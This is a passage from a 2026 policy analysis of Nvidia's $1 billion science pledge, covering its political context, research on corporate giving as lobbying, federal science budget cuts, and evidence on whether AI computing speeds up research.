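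Nvidia also had reason to care about competition policy. Press reports in 2024 described a Justice Department inquiry into whether Nvidia used its dominance to discourage customers from buying elsewhere. Trump said in July 2025 that he had considered breaking Nvidia up before he learned how hard that would be. The Federal Trade Commission cleared Nvidia's $5 billion investment in its rival Intel that December. The same month, Nvidia made a licensing deal with Groq, structured in a way that can avoid the review a full takeover would receive.

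Nvidia needed the government to keep treating it as a manufacturer whose customers had smuggled chips, not as a participant in the smuggling. The Justice Department had taken that view in a case it announced in December 2025, against a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. A harder case concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that US officials were investigating over diverted chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang has known about that investigation since 2024, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), so at least one politically dangerous inquiry was already open when Nvidia made its pledge.

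### From the accord to the Senate hearing

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September | Nvidia joins the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 8 October | Nvidia announces the pledge, and Huang receives the National Medal of Science |
| 12 November | Huang resigns |
| 15 November | The Commerce Department releases the remote-access rule |
| 17 November | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping Hopper chips to China, and its board rules out Huang's return |
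| 23 November | The board reinstates Huang, and Trump claims credit |
| 1 December | House members question Huang in private, and Nvidia announces manufacturing and training plans in Washington |
| 3 December | Huang testifies to the Senate Banking Committee |

The accord commits six companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight of their AI (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). It is voluntary and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). It probably constrains Nvidia less than OpenAI or Anthropic, because Nvidia earns its money from chips and the accord is mostly about the models that run on them. Signing also put Huang beside the president. That day, Trump spoke in favour of building data centres faster, which would directly increase demand for Nvidia's products (The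 Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

Nine days later Huang received one of the country's highest scientific honours, a medal awarded by the president. Constantin lists AMD's chief executive Lisa Su, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Elon Musk among the other recipients at the summit. AMD and Google also made pledges that day. Huang and Su are engineers whose companies have changed scientific computing, so there is a case for both on merit. But honouring executives on the day their companies make pledges makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the medal rewards their work or the pledge.

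Huang resigned after reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset, PBS News reported. On 17 November Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, told analysts that the board did not intend to bring him back. The company also set up a standing board committee on national security and export controls, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

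The board changed its mind within a week. Administration officials spent a weekend planning Huang's return and gave Nvidia assurances, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. Huang later testified that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Trump said in an interview, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (quoted in Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*).

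In Nvidia's account, the government played a smaller role. Orton's *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026) reports that the vote was unanimous and followed discussions with Huang and input from senior officials. Jones said reinstating Huang was in the best interests of shareholders, employees, partners and customers. Investors evidently agreed, as the shares opened 33 per cent higher, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after Trump pressed board* (2026).

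Congress was less welcoming, and House members questioned Huang for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Two days later, after years of denials, he told senators that he now believed people were smuggling computers that contain Nvidia's chips. He maintained that Nvidia follows the export rules but can't control where its chips go once they enter the supply chain. He also said under questioning that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, at least five months after Huang first heard of the investigation.

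Both sides at the hearing appealed to the idea of a national race. Huang told the committee that America must win it (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026). Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, started from the same premise and concluded that the door to China "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Nvidia can't use this argument freely, because it makes a gift to American science look patriotic but also makes chip sales to China look disloyal.

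### Nvidia's other promises

The science pledge is one of the smaller commitments Nvidia has made in public. In April 2025 it said that it and its manufacturing partners would produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States within four years. That figure is the value of the goods, not Nvidia's spending, so it can't be compared directly with the pledge. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in cash in Intel, which is a more direct comparison. The federal government had taken a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel weeks earlier, so taxpayers gained when Intel's shares rose on news of Nvidia's investment.

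On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced that it was working with suppliers such as TSMC, Corning and Micron to expand American production. It linked this work to more than 300,000 manufacturing jobs, a figure from a Stanford policy brief on all data centre investment projected for the United States in 2026. Most of those jobs would therefore depend on other companies' decisions. The more specific promises were modest. Four colleges plan to try out Nvidia's courses, a Washington-area electricians' union will pilot training, and Northeastern University will build a testbed for 6G wireless networks with the company.

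All of these commitments suit an administration that often talks about factories, jobs and American leadership. Nvidia may have chosen them for that reason, or it may be describing investments it wanted to make anyway in words the president likes. Companies also described their investments in the administration's preferred terms under Joe Biden, though those terms were different.

The $500 billion promise, on paper five hundred times the size of the science pledge, did not prevent the new licence requirement for the H20, the decision Nvidia most wanted to avoid. On 14 April 2025, the day Nvidia made the promise, the government told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. The promise may have helped in July, when the administration reversed its position, but so might Huang's meeting with Trump that month or the trade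 talks with China.

### Research on giving as lobbying

Economists have looked for political motives in corporate charity by checking whether companies' donations track their political interests. The best-known study, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020) by Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues, examined the charitable foundations of large American companies. A company may support a hospital because its employees live nearby, because the hospital is good, or because the local member of Congress will notice. The first two reasons change slowly, so the researchers used events that suddenly changed only the political reason.

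The researchers mainly studied what happened when representatives changed committees. They used lobbying records to find the issues each company cared about and the congressional committees that handled them. When a representative joined one of those committees, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that representative's district, though nothing about the charities had changed. Donations from the company's political action committee, which legally funds election campaigns, rose in a similar pattern. When a representative left Congress, foundation giving in the district fell for a time. The researchers also found that foundations favoured charities with personal links to politicians, such as those with a politician on the board.

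"Tax-Exempt Lobbying", a 2020 paper, estimated that political motives may explain 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving. That amount is about two and a half times what the companies' political action committees gave each year, and 35 per cent of spending on federal lobbying. Voters rarely see this political giving because a foundation does not have to report a gift to a museum as political. Taxpayers subsidise it through the tax exemption.

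The design is convincing because a committee appointment has little to do with how much a district's charities need money. But the study measures only what companies do, so it can't show that the giving influenced politicians. Its results are also an average across many companies, and the 6.3 per cent is a share of dollars, not the probability that a given donation is political.

Nvidia's pledge also differs from the gifts in the study because Nvidia announced it publicly at the White House and its beneficiaries are spread across federal policy priorities instead of one politician's district. That visibility makes the pledge easier for voters to judge but more useful for pleasing a president. The research therefore makes a political motive plausible but doesn't show how much it influenced the pledge.

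*Hall of Mirrors* (2021), a later study by an overlapping team, examined the public comments that companies and nonprofits submit on new federal rules. The researchers found that a nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rule as a company soon after receiving a donation from it, and that the two comments tended to be more similar than usual. They could not tell whether the donations changed the nonprofits' views or went to groups that already agreed, but either would help the donor by making its view appear to have independent support.

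Research on campaign donations gives the clearest evidence on access. In a 2016 experiment, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman arranged for a political group to request meetings with 191 congressional offices. The group told some offices that the attendees were donors and told others only that they were constituents. Senior policymakers were three to four times as likely to attend when they expected donors. A meeting lets a company make its case while others wait, though it doesn't guarantee a favourable decision. Huang already had that kind of access to Trump before October 2026, so the pledge could only maintain or slightly improve it.

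### Did the pledge buy favour?

Nvidia certainly had enough at stake to make the attempt worthwhile. If the Hopper chips it sold to China had the same gross margin as its products did in late 2025, and Nvidia bore the whole tariff, one quarter's sales would have earned it nearly $1.2 billion after the tariff, more than the entire pledge. A year's instalment of $200 million would pay for itself if it raised the chance of keeping those sales for another year by about four percentage points. But the same arithmetic would justify almost any gift by a company this large, so it is weak evidence of why Nvidia made this one.

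Timing is weak evidence too. The pledge came nine days after the accord, five weeks before the resignation and six weeks before Trump's intervention. Nvidia and Washington had so many dealings that almost any announcement by the company would have fallen close to some government decision. Several of the favours that critics point to came before the pledge. Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, ten months earlier. The same month, Congress left out of its annual defence bill a proposal to make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones, after Nvidia had lobbied against it. Ordinary lobbying and Huang's friendship with Trump are enough to explain both.

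Ten other companies also made pledges on 8 October, which makes a special bargain with Nvidia less likely. A political motive is still possible, because all eleven may have wanted the administration's goodwill. If so, they paid for general access rather than a specific favour. This version of the criticism seems the most plausible to both sceptics and donors who followed others' lead, but it is also the hardest to test, since nobody has to ask for anything.

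Microsoft's experience shows that such goodwill can offer little protection. The company made its Genesis Mission pledge in July, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, was a guest of honour at the October summit. That morning the administration suspended Microsoft from the programme through which employers sponsor foreign staff for permanent residency, citing alleged fraud. The administration's treatment of Nvidia was mixed. The remote-access rule came 38 days after Nvidia's pledge and restricted sales in markets the company wanted to keep.

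However, BIS (2026), the export-control bureau, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written that rule and directed its release, although the bureau normally writes its own rules. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cites three people who said that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff in the preceding months to approve H200 sales to China faster. Part of the administration may have been helping Nvidia while another part was tightening the rules. If the report is right, it is the best available evidence of favourable treatment, but it doesn't connect that treatment to the science pledge.

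The continuing investigation is probably a poor test of the claim, because Congress runs it, not Trump. A gift that pleased the White House would be unlikely to silence Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat. The administration's own conduct is more relevant, and it favored Huang. Trump announced that the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, although Trump also told Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance.

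Trump had stronger reasons than the pledge to want Huang back. Officials told CBS News that he was worried about the economy. He also watches the stock market closely. Nvidia is worth trillions of dollars, so a 33 per cent rise in its share price is worth roughly a thousand times the pledge, and millions of Americans own the shares through their pension funds.

Critics have mostly attacked the chip sales and Huang's closeness to the president. Warren accused Huang of risking national security for profit and asked "why our government let him do that". Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer promised to investigate anyone "selling out our national security for financial gain". Nvidia and the administration describe the pledge as support for American scientists, and Kratsios said the companies' commitments would channel billions into science. The pledge could both help researchers and please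 the president.

### Evidence that would decide between the accounts

Nvidia's internal records would be the most direct evidence, because they would show when the company began planning the pledge, who proposed the $1 billion figure, and whether the people involved also worked on export licences. A plan that its research staff drew up in early 2026 would support Nvidia's account, while an email from its lobbyists linking the sum to a licence would support the critics. Scott has demanded that Nvidia preserve all documents related to the hearing, but these may not include papers on the pledge.

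The government's records matter as much. If the White House approached all eleven companies with a suggested amount, the pledge would look more like a response to pressure than an attempt to buy something. Licence files could show whether Nvidia's applications moved faster after 8 October, and whether they moved faster than AMD's for similar chips. Comparing Nvidia with companies that pledged nothing would be better still, but few of them export advanced AI chips, so a difference could easily arise by chance. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December, and senators could ask him in what order his department handled the applications.

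Researchers could test whether the pledge wins Nvidia political support by studying public comments on the remote-access rule, which are open until 19 January 2027. If Nvidia names the universities and cloud providers that benefit from its pledge, researchers can compare those institutions' comments with the company's, as *Hall of Mirrors* did for other donors. They would also need to check what the same institutions said about earlier export rules, because many universities opposed tight controls on technology long before Nvidia offered them anything.

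## Can company computing make up for shrinking federal research budgets?

Company computing can replace only a small part of what federal research money pays for. Nvidia's pledge comes to $200 million a year if the company spreads it evenly, while four of the main civilian science budgets total about $71.6 billion. Most of that federal money pays for people, buildings and equipment. Congress refused most of the cuts Trump wanted, so those budgets have shrunk much less than he proposed, but some agencies have been slow to hand out the money. The pledges could still help many university scientists, who lack computing and get little from the government.

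### What Trump requested, Congress passed and agencies spent

The president's budget request is only a proposal. Congress decides by law how much each agency may spend in a fiscal year, which runs from October to September. The agency then has to award the money. News reports about "cuts" can refer to a reduction at any of these steps.

The table below covers the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health (NIH), NASA's science missions and DOE's Office of Science, which pays for basic research in fields such as physics and chemistry. The NSF and NIH figures come from George Mason University. The 2025 and 2026 budgets for NASA and DOE come from e-mc2.gr's *Congress set to reject Trump's major budget cuts*. NASA's 2027 request comes from McKenzie (2026), *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*, and DOE's comes from a university newsletter,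 *PRESIDENT RELEASES FY 27 BUDGET REQUEST*.

| Billions of dollars | 2025 passed | 2026 requested | 2026 passed | 2027 requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 9.06 | 3.90 | 8.75 | 3.96 |
| NIH | 46.80 | 28.35 | 47.22 | 41.43 |
| NASA science | 7.33 | about 3.9 | 7.25 | about 3.9 |
| DOE Office of Science | 8.24 | about 7.1 | 8.40 | about 7.3 |
| **Total** | **71.4** | **about 43.3** | **71.6** | **about 56.6** |

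Trump asked Congress to cut the four budgets by about 40 per cent for 2026, but Congress left their total almost unchanged. NSF lost 3.4 per cent, while NIH and the Office of Science gained slightly. Prices rose faster than the total, so the agencies could afford a little less than before. For 2027, Trump requested a cut of about 21 per cent, or $15 billion.

By early December 2026 Congress had not settled the 2027 budget, and a stopgap law was funding agencies at 2026 levels until 11 December. House appropriators want to give NSF $7 billion, a fifth less than in 2026. McKenzie reported that they would cut its research account by only 10 per cent, but COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) explains that the account would also have to cover science education, which now has its own budget of $938 million. Measured against the two 2026 budgets combined, the cut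 is about 21 per cent. House appropriators would also cut NASA's science missions by 17 per cent but give the Office of Science $125 million more, according to the newsletter *APPROPRIATIONS UPDATE*.

Senate appropriators have been more generous than the House, proposing modest increases for NSF and NASA science, McKenzie (2026) reported in November in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, puts the Senate figure for NSF at about $8.83 billion. If the two chambers agreed on the midpoint of their proposals, NSF would get about $7.9 billion, roughly a tenth less than in 2026.

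Scientists received federal grants more slowly in 2026 than in earlier years. By mid-April, NSF had awarded 613 grants, about a fifth of the usual number at that point in the year, according to APS News' *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (2026). NIH had made about 10,000 awards, compared with around 18,000 in earlier years. In May, *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities* (Garisto, 2026) reported that NSF might be limiting money to certain universities, for unclear reasons. Nine days before the fiscal year ended, NSF was still more than $1 billion behind on its grants, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026).

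Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes the New York Times as reporting that NSF withheld $1.4 billion over the year, about a fifth of its main research budget. *THE WEEK OF OCT 5, 2026* (2026), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, put the unspent sum at $1 billion. The figures may differ because an agency can withhold money from research grants and still spend it on something else. NSF normally has two years to spend its research budget, so some of the money may still reach laboratories. But a group whose grant ran out in the summer can't pay a student in September with money that might arrive the following spring.

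NSF also moved money internally. Its research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, but Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculated that the agency's six traditional research directorates, which cover fields such as biology and engineering, lost $860 million, or 16 per cent. The social sciences lost 40 per cent and biology 27 per cent. About a third of the $860 million went to a newer directorate for technology and partnerships, which by law gives a large part of its budget to small businesses. Congress had told NSF not to cut any directorate by more than 5 per cent from its 2024 level, but all six lost more than that.

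### Nvidia's $200 million in comparison

| Sum | Amount | Multiple of Nvidia's $200 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| The four budgets, 2026 | $71.6 billion | 358 |
| Cut to the four that Trump requested for 2027 | $15.0 billion | 75 |
| Cut to NSF that House appropriators proposed for 2027 | $1.75 billion | 9 |
| NSF money withheld in 2026, as the New York Times reported | $1.4 billion | 7 |
| Loss to NSF's six traditional directorates, 2024 to 2026 | $0.86 billion | 4 |

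Nvidia would need seven years to give away as much as NSF withheld in one year, and only part of the pledge is for universities.

Even with the other companies included, the pledges are small compared with the four budgets. In late November, Wilkinson put all industry commitments to the Genesis Mission at $2.5 billion. The pledges from July and October add up to about $3.2 billion, so the October total probably included some offers from July. Spread over five years, $2.5 billion would be $500 million a year, or 0.7 per cent of the four budgets. That could perhaps offset a cut of the same size, provided scientists had been spending the lost money on computing.

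### The July hearing

Kratsios defended the administration's science budget before the House science committee on 22 July, the day the Genesis Mission expanded to other agencies. He said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). This was the administration's plan, and Congress had not yet decided.

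He also said that the $5 billion for Genesis would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, so it is not an extra $5 billion for science. The effect on other research depends on what the agencies contribute. Other research loses no money if NASA lets DOE train models on its old telescope data, or if NSF puts the Genesis name on an AI project it already planned to fund. But if NSF holds a new competition for AI projects within a fixed budget, it has less to spend on everything else. The White House gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how much of the $5 billion will come at the expense of other research.

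Committee members asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants and large gaps between NSF's planned 2026 spending and what it had allocated. He said he wasn't aware of the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funded. Care in choosing projects could explain a delay of a few weeks, but it doesn't explain well why NSF had made a fifth of its usual awards by April and was still at least $1 billion short at the end of September.

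### Who should choose the grants?

The most heated part of the hearing concerned a rule proposed by the White House Office of Management and Budget. At NSF, outside scientists now rate each proposal, and a programme officer, usually a scientist on the agency's staff, recommends which ones to fund. Under the proposed rule, political appointees could choose which proposals to fund, and scientists' ratings would no longer determine the outcome.

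Thousands of scientists, including several Nobel laureates, have objected to the proposal. Song (2026) reported in *How Trump's "America First" Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out* that the government had received nearly 500,000 public comments on it. Many physicists worry about its limits on international collaboration. In 2012, physicists discovered the Higgs boson, which is linked to how other particles get their mass, at a laboratory near Geneva that no single country could easily have afforded. One physicist who took part told Song that the rule would have stifled that work. Another wrote in a public comment that the United States would not only fall behind but step aside.

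Kratsios replied that the change was necessary because fewer grants now went to groundbreaking or unusual ideas, and that NSF would still choose on merit. Many scientists agree with the first point, since review panels have a reputation for preferring safe projects. But appointees wouldn't necessarily choose better. An appointee could rescue a daring proposal that a panel had marked down, or reject an excellent one because of its subject or the applicant's university. NSF could make panels less cautious in other ways, for instance by letting each reviewer pick one proposal to fund regardless of its average score.

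The rule was still a proposal in late November. Senate appropriators did not try to block it, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, although they would stop the White House from lowering the overhead rates universities charge to their grants. If the rule takes effect, a laboratory could lose its funding even if Congress gives NSF everything it asks for.

### Did DOE divert research money to Genesis?

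Some of DOE's critics say the department is already funding Genesis with money from other science. Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* argues that Genesis has no new appropriations and draws on the existing Office of Science budget. Another Granted AI article says nuclear physics has been the first field to suffer. The company sells grant-writing software and stands to gain when applicants are worried, so its claims alone are weak evidence.

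Gil, who also runs DOE's science programmes, disputed reports of diverted research funds in a November interview, AIP's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). Some of the public record supports him. Congress increased the Office of Science's budget by about $160 million in 2026. It had also set aside $150 million for scientific AI models and a science cloud in the tax and spending law of July 2025, so Genesis has had some new money. In late September the department opened its annual competition for basic research, worth up to $400 million, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Up to $400 Million for Basic Research* (2026) lists nuclear physics among the eligible fields.

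The critics appear to be partly right, however. DOE's three rounds of Genesis awards add up to about $730 million. The two sources of new money provide $310 million, so about $420 million must come from elsewhere. Some of that will come from future budgets, because the larger awards last three years, and other parts of DOE may be paying for the reactor project Prometheus. Even so, DOE has probably used some money it could have spent on other research.

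Whether "diverted" is a fair word is partly subjective. Agencies have some freedom to set priorities within a budget, and a nuclear physicist who wins a Genesis award is still doing nuclear physics. But the first awards went largely to national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*), so a university group could easily have lost out. Comparing what each Office of Science programme spent on ordinary grants in 2025 and 2026 would settle most of the argument.

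The administration's 2027 budget request would have made the conflict worse by cutting $1.1 billion from the Office of Science and giving a new DOE office for AI and quantum computing $1.2 billion left over from the 2021 infrastructure law. APS News noted that the request contained no money for the American Science Cloud, which DOE calls the cornerstone of the Genesis platform. Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion, and Senate appropriators proposed capping Genesis work across three DOE offices at about $468 million.

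In June, Gil told Axios (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026) that Congress had to appropriate more for research if his work was to last, and he has never argued that company pledges make public money unnecessary. Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff at OSTP under President Biden, told Tech Policy Press that Genesis should be one part of federal research and not a substitute for other agencies' work.

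### What credits cannot buy

Federal science budgets pay for staff, daily operations, ships, satellites and laboratories, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The President's FY27 Budget Request*. NIH grants more than 80 per cent of its money to universities and other institutions, which spend much of it on salaries. Computing credits can't pay those salaries, buy a microscope or cover its service contract.

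Company computing also can't replace field work. NSF ended its lease on the Nathaniel B. Palmer, an icebreaking research ship, in 2025, and Trump has asked for $900 million to build a replacement. Until scientists have another ship, those who relied on the Palmer to sample Antarctic waters will have fewer samples to analyse.

Long-term measurements are the hardest to replace. Scientists have recorded carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa in Hawaii since 1958, and the record is valuable because it is so long. If the station closed for two years, a model could estimate the missing values from other stations, but nobody could go back and measure them. Trump's 2027 budget request included major cuts to climate monitoring at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the observatory there.

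Computing is a small part of what scientists have requested. In September the Energy Sciences Coalition (2026), which represents researchers in universities, industry and national laboratories, asked the administration to give the Office of Science $1.6 billion more in 2028 than in 2026. It wanted $400 million for basic research, $520 million for facilities, $100 million for education and training, and $600 million for national projects such as Genesis, quantum computing and fusion. Free GPU time would help mainly with part of the work on national projects.

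### A laboratory that gains credits and loses its grant

Imagine a university group that designs materials for batteries. It has a federal grant of $300,000 a year, which it spends as follows:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| One postdoctoral researcher | $85,000 |
| Two PhD students, including tuition | $100,000 |
| Chemicals and instrument time | $20,000 |
| GPU time | $10,000 |
| University overheads | $85,000 |
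| **Total** | **$300,000** |

If a research group loses a grant of $300,000 a year and a company gives it the same amount in compute credits, the credits replace only the $10,000 a year the group had been spending on computing. At $4 per GPU-hour, the group can now use 75,000 hours a year instead of 2,500. But it is $290,000 short for everything else, so the postdoc and the students leave, and the professor has no money for chemicals.

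Suppose a complete study takes half a year of one person's time and 1,250 GPU-hours. With the grant alone, the three researchers had time for six studies a year but enough computing for only two. After they leave, the professor can spare about a fifth of a year from teaching.

| | Studies there is time for | Studies there is computing for | Studies finished in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant only | 6 | 2 | 2 |
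| Grant and credits | 6 | 62 | 6 |
| Credits only | fewer than 1 | 60 | fewer than 1 |

The figures are invented, and a group that needs little computing would gain much less from the credits. But the example shows that the credits can triple a laboratory's output if its grant continues and be nearly useless if the grant ends.

The last row may be too pessimistic for some fields. AI agents can now write code, run simulations and analyse the results, so credits for an AI model buy a small part of a student's work. A professor who works entirely on a computer might finish several studies alone. But the battery group still needs someone to make and test the material. And a university that trains no students will have no experienced researchers to hire later.

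### The case for the pledges

Many academics have too little computing power. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 AI researchers at 35 institutions, and two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing power three out of five or lower. The survey was small and covered only AI researchers, who need more GPUs than most scientists, but chemists and biologists increasingly use the same methods. The battery group had the same problem before it lost its grant, when its staff had time for four more studies but no machines to run them on.

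The main public alternative is the National AI Research Resource, through which NSF and other agencies give researchers free access to computing, data and AI models. In 2023 a federal task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, or about $430 million a year, but Congress hasn't provided money on that scale. McKenzie reported that the Coalition for National Science Funding, which campaigns for a larger NSF budget, told House appropriators in spring 2026 that the resource was still "in a small pilot phase".

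The pledge's $200 million a year in computing is almost half of what the task force wanted for the whole national resource. Nvidia gave the pilot $30 million worth of computing and software over two years, by its own valuation, so the new pledge could be a large increase, depending on how much of it goes to universities. Gil has also complained of a gap in the government's own AI supercomputing, and DOE has even more reason to accept machines from companies after Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request.

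There is little sign so far that politicians are using the pledges as an excuse to cut public research, which is a common worry. Trump sent Congress his 2027 request in April, six months before Nvidia's announcement, and the Senate's bills, released five weeks after the announcement, included slightly more money for NSF. The risk may grow if officials keep combining credits and appropriations into a single total for science.

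Nvidia could make its credits more useful by adding cash. Under an even split, a tenth of the universities' $67 million a year would pay for about 45 programmers, at $150,000 each including benefits, to help laboratories that have never used a GPU.

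## Will more AI and computing speed up science?

More AI and computing will probably speed up research a great deal where most of the work happens on a computer, but much less where scientists have to grow cells, build machines or follow patients. In 2026 AI advanced mathematics and theoretical physics faster than almost anyone had expected. The Genesis Mission has started 297 projects, but so far its leaders have described time savings rather than discoveries.

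### What would doubling mean?

The Department of Energy (DOE) wants the Genesis Mission to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade. Productivity is output divided by inputs such as money or researchers' time. The inputs are fairly easy to count, but there is no agreement on what counts as output. In October 2026, more than ten months after setting the goal, DOE announced an initiative to help reach it through metascience, the study of how research works. The announcement is one sentence long and doesn't include a measure.

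Papers are the easiest output to count and to inflate. A chemist who splits one study into two papers doubles her paper count without learning anything more, and AI that drafts text makes this easier. Patents are closer to practical use, but companies also file them to block competitors, and a discovery about black holes may never lead to one.

Drug approvals matter more to the public, but they come a decade or more after the research begins, so most drugs that reach American patients in 2035 will come from work that started before the Genesis Mission. Scannell and colleagues (2012) found in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, so even stopping the decline would be an achievement.

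New tools change the time it takes to get a result sooner than they change other measures of scientific speed, and companies and laboratories quote this measure most often. But it covers only the stage someone chose to time, and a quick result may be worthless.

How much AI raises a laboratory's productivity can depend on the measure. Suppose a hypothetical drug laboratory adopts AI and keeps the same staff and budget. Its productivity doubles if measured by papers, which rise from 10 a year to 20, but rises by only a quarter if measured by patents, which go from four to five. It rises by half if measured by the speed of finding a promising compound, which takes two years instead of three. Measured by drug approvals, it stays at zero, because the laboratory wins none in the next ten years.

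Economic growth per researcher is a broader measure of research productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that it halves about every 13 years in the United States. If that continued, research productivity would fall by about 40 per cent in the decade in which DOE wants it to double. But growth depends on much besides science, so this measure couldn't show whether the Genesis Mission was responsible for a change.

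### Projects and results in the first year

The U.S. Department of Energy chose its 297 projects from more than 5,000 proposals. That shows strong demand for the money, but it doesn't measure scientific results. In its October announcement, the department described what the teams with larger awards will do. A group at the University of California San Diego will make a database of RNA structures five times larger so that AI models can learn from it. A group at MIT will use AI to speed up supercomputer calculations in particle physics. Gil said in the same announcement that the teams had "already demonstrated what is possible", but the project descriptions cover work that is still planned.

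Many discoveries are unlikely this soon. The Department of Energy selected the first teams only in July, so even most of the nine-month projects can't finish before spring 2027. After a September 2026 update, the department's web page for the programme, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), described its challenges, platform, partners and funding, but no finished discoveries.

The closest thing to a result is from Argonne National Laboratory. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* covers a December blog post in which Gil and Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, reviewed the first year. Buck said a project with Argonne had cut the time needed to simulate materials, collect data and report on them from weeks to days. "Weeks to days" could mean three weeks to two days, or two weeks to nine days. Buck isn't a neutral judge, because Nvidia supplies the hardware and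 is involved in more than 170 of the small projects, but Argonne could easily publish the timings.

Some of the other claims are targets. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, MIT, Nvidia and others are building a "digital twin", or computer replica, of SPARC, a fusion reactor meant to produce, by 2028, more energy from fusion than goes into heating its fuel. Gil wants experiments guided by the replica to reach that goal within weeks or months of SPARC starting up. He compared this with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which he said needed nearly 20 years to achieve the only energy gain so far. The comparison gives AI too much credit, because SPARC uses magnets rather than Livermore's lasers, and its designers can learn from decades of experiments with magnetic machines.

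Fermilab engineers want AI to help design microchips that survive radiation and extreme cold. Through a project called AXESS, they aim to cut the time from a chip's specification to its manufacture from months to weeks (Fermilab, 2026). The project was still a proposal when Fermilab published its feature. This target is separate from Nvidia's similar claim about its quantum software.

### How did Fermilab save four months?

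Nvidia's claim is about a different, completed task. A team at Fermilab used CUDA-Q Logical, Nvidia's software for planning quantum computers that correct their own errors, to do in three weeks what would normally have taken about five months. Stanciuc attributed the figures to Anna Grassellino, Fermilab's chief technology officer.

The team was comparing designs for a machine that doesn't exist yet. To plan a calculation on such a machine, physicists have to choose an algorithm, an error-correcting code and a type of hardware. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Nvidia expands CUDA-Q platform to support fault-tolerant quantum processors* that the code changes the physical resources an application needs. A better algorithm may therefore need more qubits than a worse one if it runs on less suitable hardware, so the physicists have to work out each combination.

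They have usually done this with separate programs, converting each one's output by hand for the next. *CUDA-Q Logical* (McCaskey, Lietz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's software connects the steps. The physicist specifies once what the calculation should do. The software then assigns it to a generic machine, adds an error-correcting code, fits the result to particular hardware with its timings and faults, and plans the control signals. To try another code, the physicist changes that step and the software recalculates every step after it. The Nvidia team tested this by sending one unchanged program through four error-correction routes, which used two codes and two hardware providers.

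Five months is about 22 weeks, so the team worked roughly seven times faster. But the five months is an estimate of how long the work would have taken, because no second team is known to have done it the old way. The estimate comes from Fermilab, which used the software, so it is better than a figure from the seller. However, Fermilab is not independent of Nvidia, because the two are partners with IBM in the quantum platform.

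McCaskey and colleagues don't show whether the software saves people time, since their five test studies check whether its estimates agree with established models and whether its parts work together. Fermilab could test this by timing two similar teams as they compare the same designs, one with the software and one without.

A sevenfold gain is believable for this task, which is repetitive and done entirely on a computer, but it would be wrong to apply that figure to Fermilab's research as a whole. The team produced estimates of what a future computer would need, and physicists can't run the calculation until someone builds that computer.

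### What studies of researchers have found

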